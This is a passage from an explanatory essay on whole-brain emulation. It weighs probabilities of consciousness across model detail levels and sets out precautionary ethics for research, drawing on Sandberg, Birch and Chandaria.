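Using the same chance of success for every theory is a simplification. A point-neuron model might have a 0.55 chance of satisfying the coarse theories but only a 0.25 chance of satisfying the spike-level ones. The total would still be 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.30. The correct theory may also be one nobody has thought of yet. If the modeller reserved a fifth of the credence for unknown theories and assumed that no model satisfied them, every figure would fall by a fifth but the ranking would stay the same.

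Extra detail can make an emulation worse, because a modeller who can't measure the added properties has to guess them. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out of their human-sized network for this reason. If poor guesses about the dendrites reduced the multicompartment model's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4, its probability of consciousness would be 0.28, slightly below that of the simpler point-neuron model.

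### What the emulation is for

Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation should usually choose more detail than the most plausible theory requires. Unnecessary detail costs money, but leaving out something necessary could mean that the emulation has no experiences. If the scan destroys the brain, it should record more than the first model will use, because engineers can add recorded detail to a model later but can't scan the brain again.

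Even the most detailed model in the example leaves a 32% chance that the emulation would not be conscious, and that figure doesn't include the risk that it would not be the same person. A 32% risk might be acceptable for someone who is about to die anyway, but it would be a strong reason for a healthy person to wait.

A researcher who wants to avoid creating a suffering subject should use the least detail that answers the research question. A regional model might be enough to study how a seizure spreads between brain areas. Studying a drug that acts on dendrites requires multicompartment neurons, but perhaps only in a small piece of simulated cortex.

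The number of runs also matters. With the probabilities above, 100 runs of a regional model would create 2.5 conscious subjects on average, while five runs of a point-neuron model would create 1.5. But the runs are not independent, because they all depend on the same theories and modelling choices. The 100 regional runs are better thought of as a 1 in 40 chance of creating 100 subjects. More runs would increase the number of subjects in that outcome without making it less likely.

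The two aims conflict, because nobody could build a reliable human emulation without first building unreliable ones, some of which might be confused or in pain. Anders Sandberg, the neuroscientist who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has warned, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

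### Precautions

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that researchers assume an emulated animal has the same moral status as the animal it copies. If an experiment on a living mouse would require an anaesthetic, the same experiment on an emulated mouse would require something equivalent.

The rule is attractive because researchers can apply it without first choosing a theory of consciousness, and ethics committees already have standards for mice. Its scope is less clear. A regional model of a mouse brain probably doesn't copy enough of the brain's internal causes to count as an emulation, but a point-neuron model with accurate wiring might. The rule would require little for existing fly models, since few places protect flies in research and only 48% of the researchers in the infant consciousness survey attributed consciousness to flies.

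The analogy between emulations and laboratory animals works better for pain than for death. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes restoring an emulation from a backup, without its most recent memories, as a partial death that may be less bad than an ordinary one. Rules about killing these animals therefore don't transfer easily to emulations.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a more graduated approach, arguing that a realistic possibility of sentience is enough to justify precautions proportionate to the risk. For example, suppose a precaution imposes a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of suffering if the emulation is conscious. It is worth taking if the probability of consciousness is above 1/20, or 0.05. In the worked example, the point-neuron model is well above this threshold and the regional model is below it.

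But the regional model would also pass the threshold if its chance of success were 0.2 rather than 0.05, and nobody knows which figure is closer. Easy precautions therefore make sense even for doubtful cases. For example, turning off simulated pain signals when an experiment doesn't need them might take very little effort. Banning a whole line of research is a much greater sacrifice and needs stronger evidence. These thresholds also assume that moral status depends on experience, which some philosophers deny.

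Precaution could delay treatments for brain disease. It could even increase suffering if the rules for emulated mice were so strict that researchers went back to living ones, which are much more likely to feel pain. These risks are a good argument against applying Sandberg's rule to every crude model, but a weaker one against inexpensive safeguards.

Over-attribution has other risks. Chandaria and colleagues warn that giving rights to unconscious systems could divert resources from people and animals and make those systems harder to monitor and test. Copying would magnify the problem, because a million unconscious copies of an emulation, each with a full claim to resources, could outweigh a city of real people. Copying would also magnify the harm of treating conscious emulations as unconscious, because a million copies could all suffer at once, possibly much faster than real time.

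A researcher can often avoid both mistakes by using a model so coarse that hardly anyone would suspect it was conscious. People who want to survive as emulations can't do this, because they need a model that is as likely as possible to be conscious. They would have to accept that it might suffer, and give it protection and resources even though it might feel nothing.
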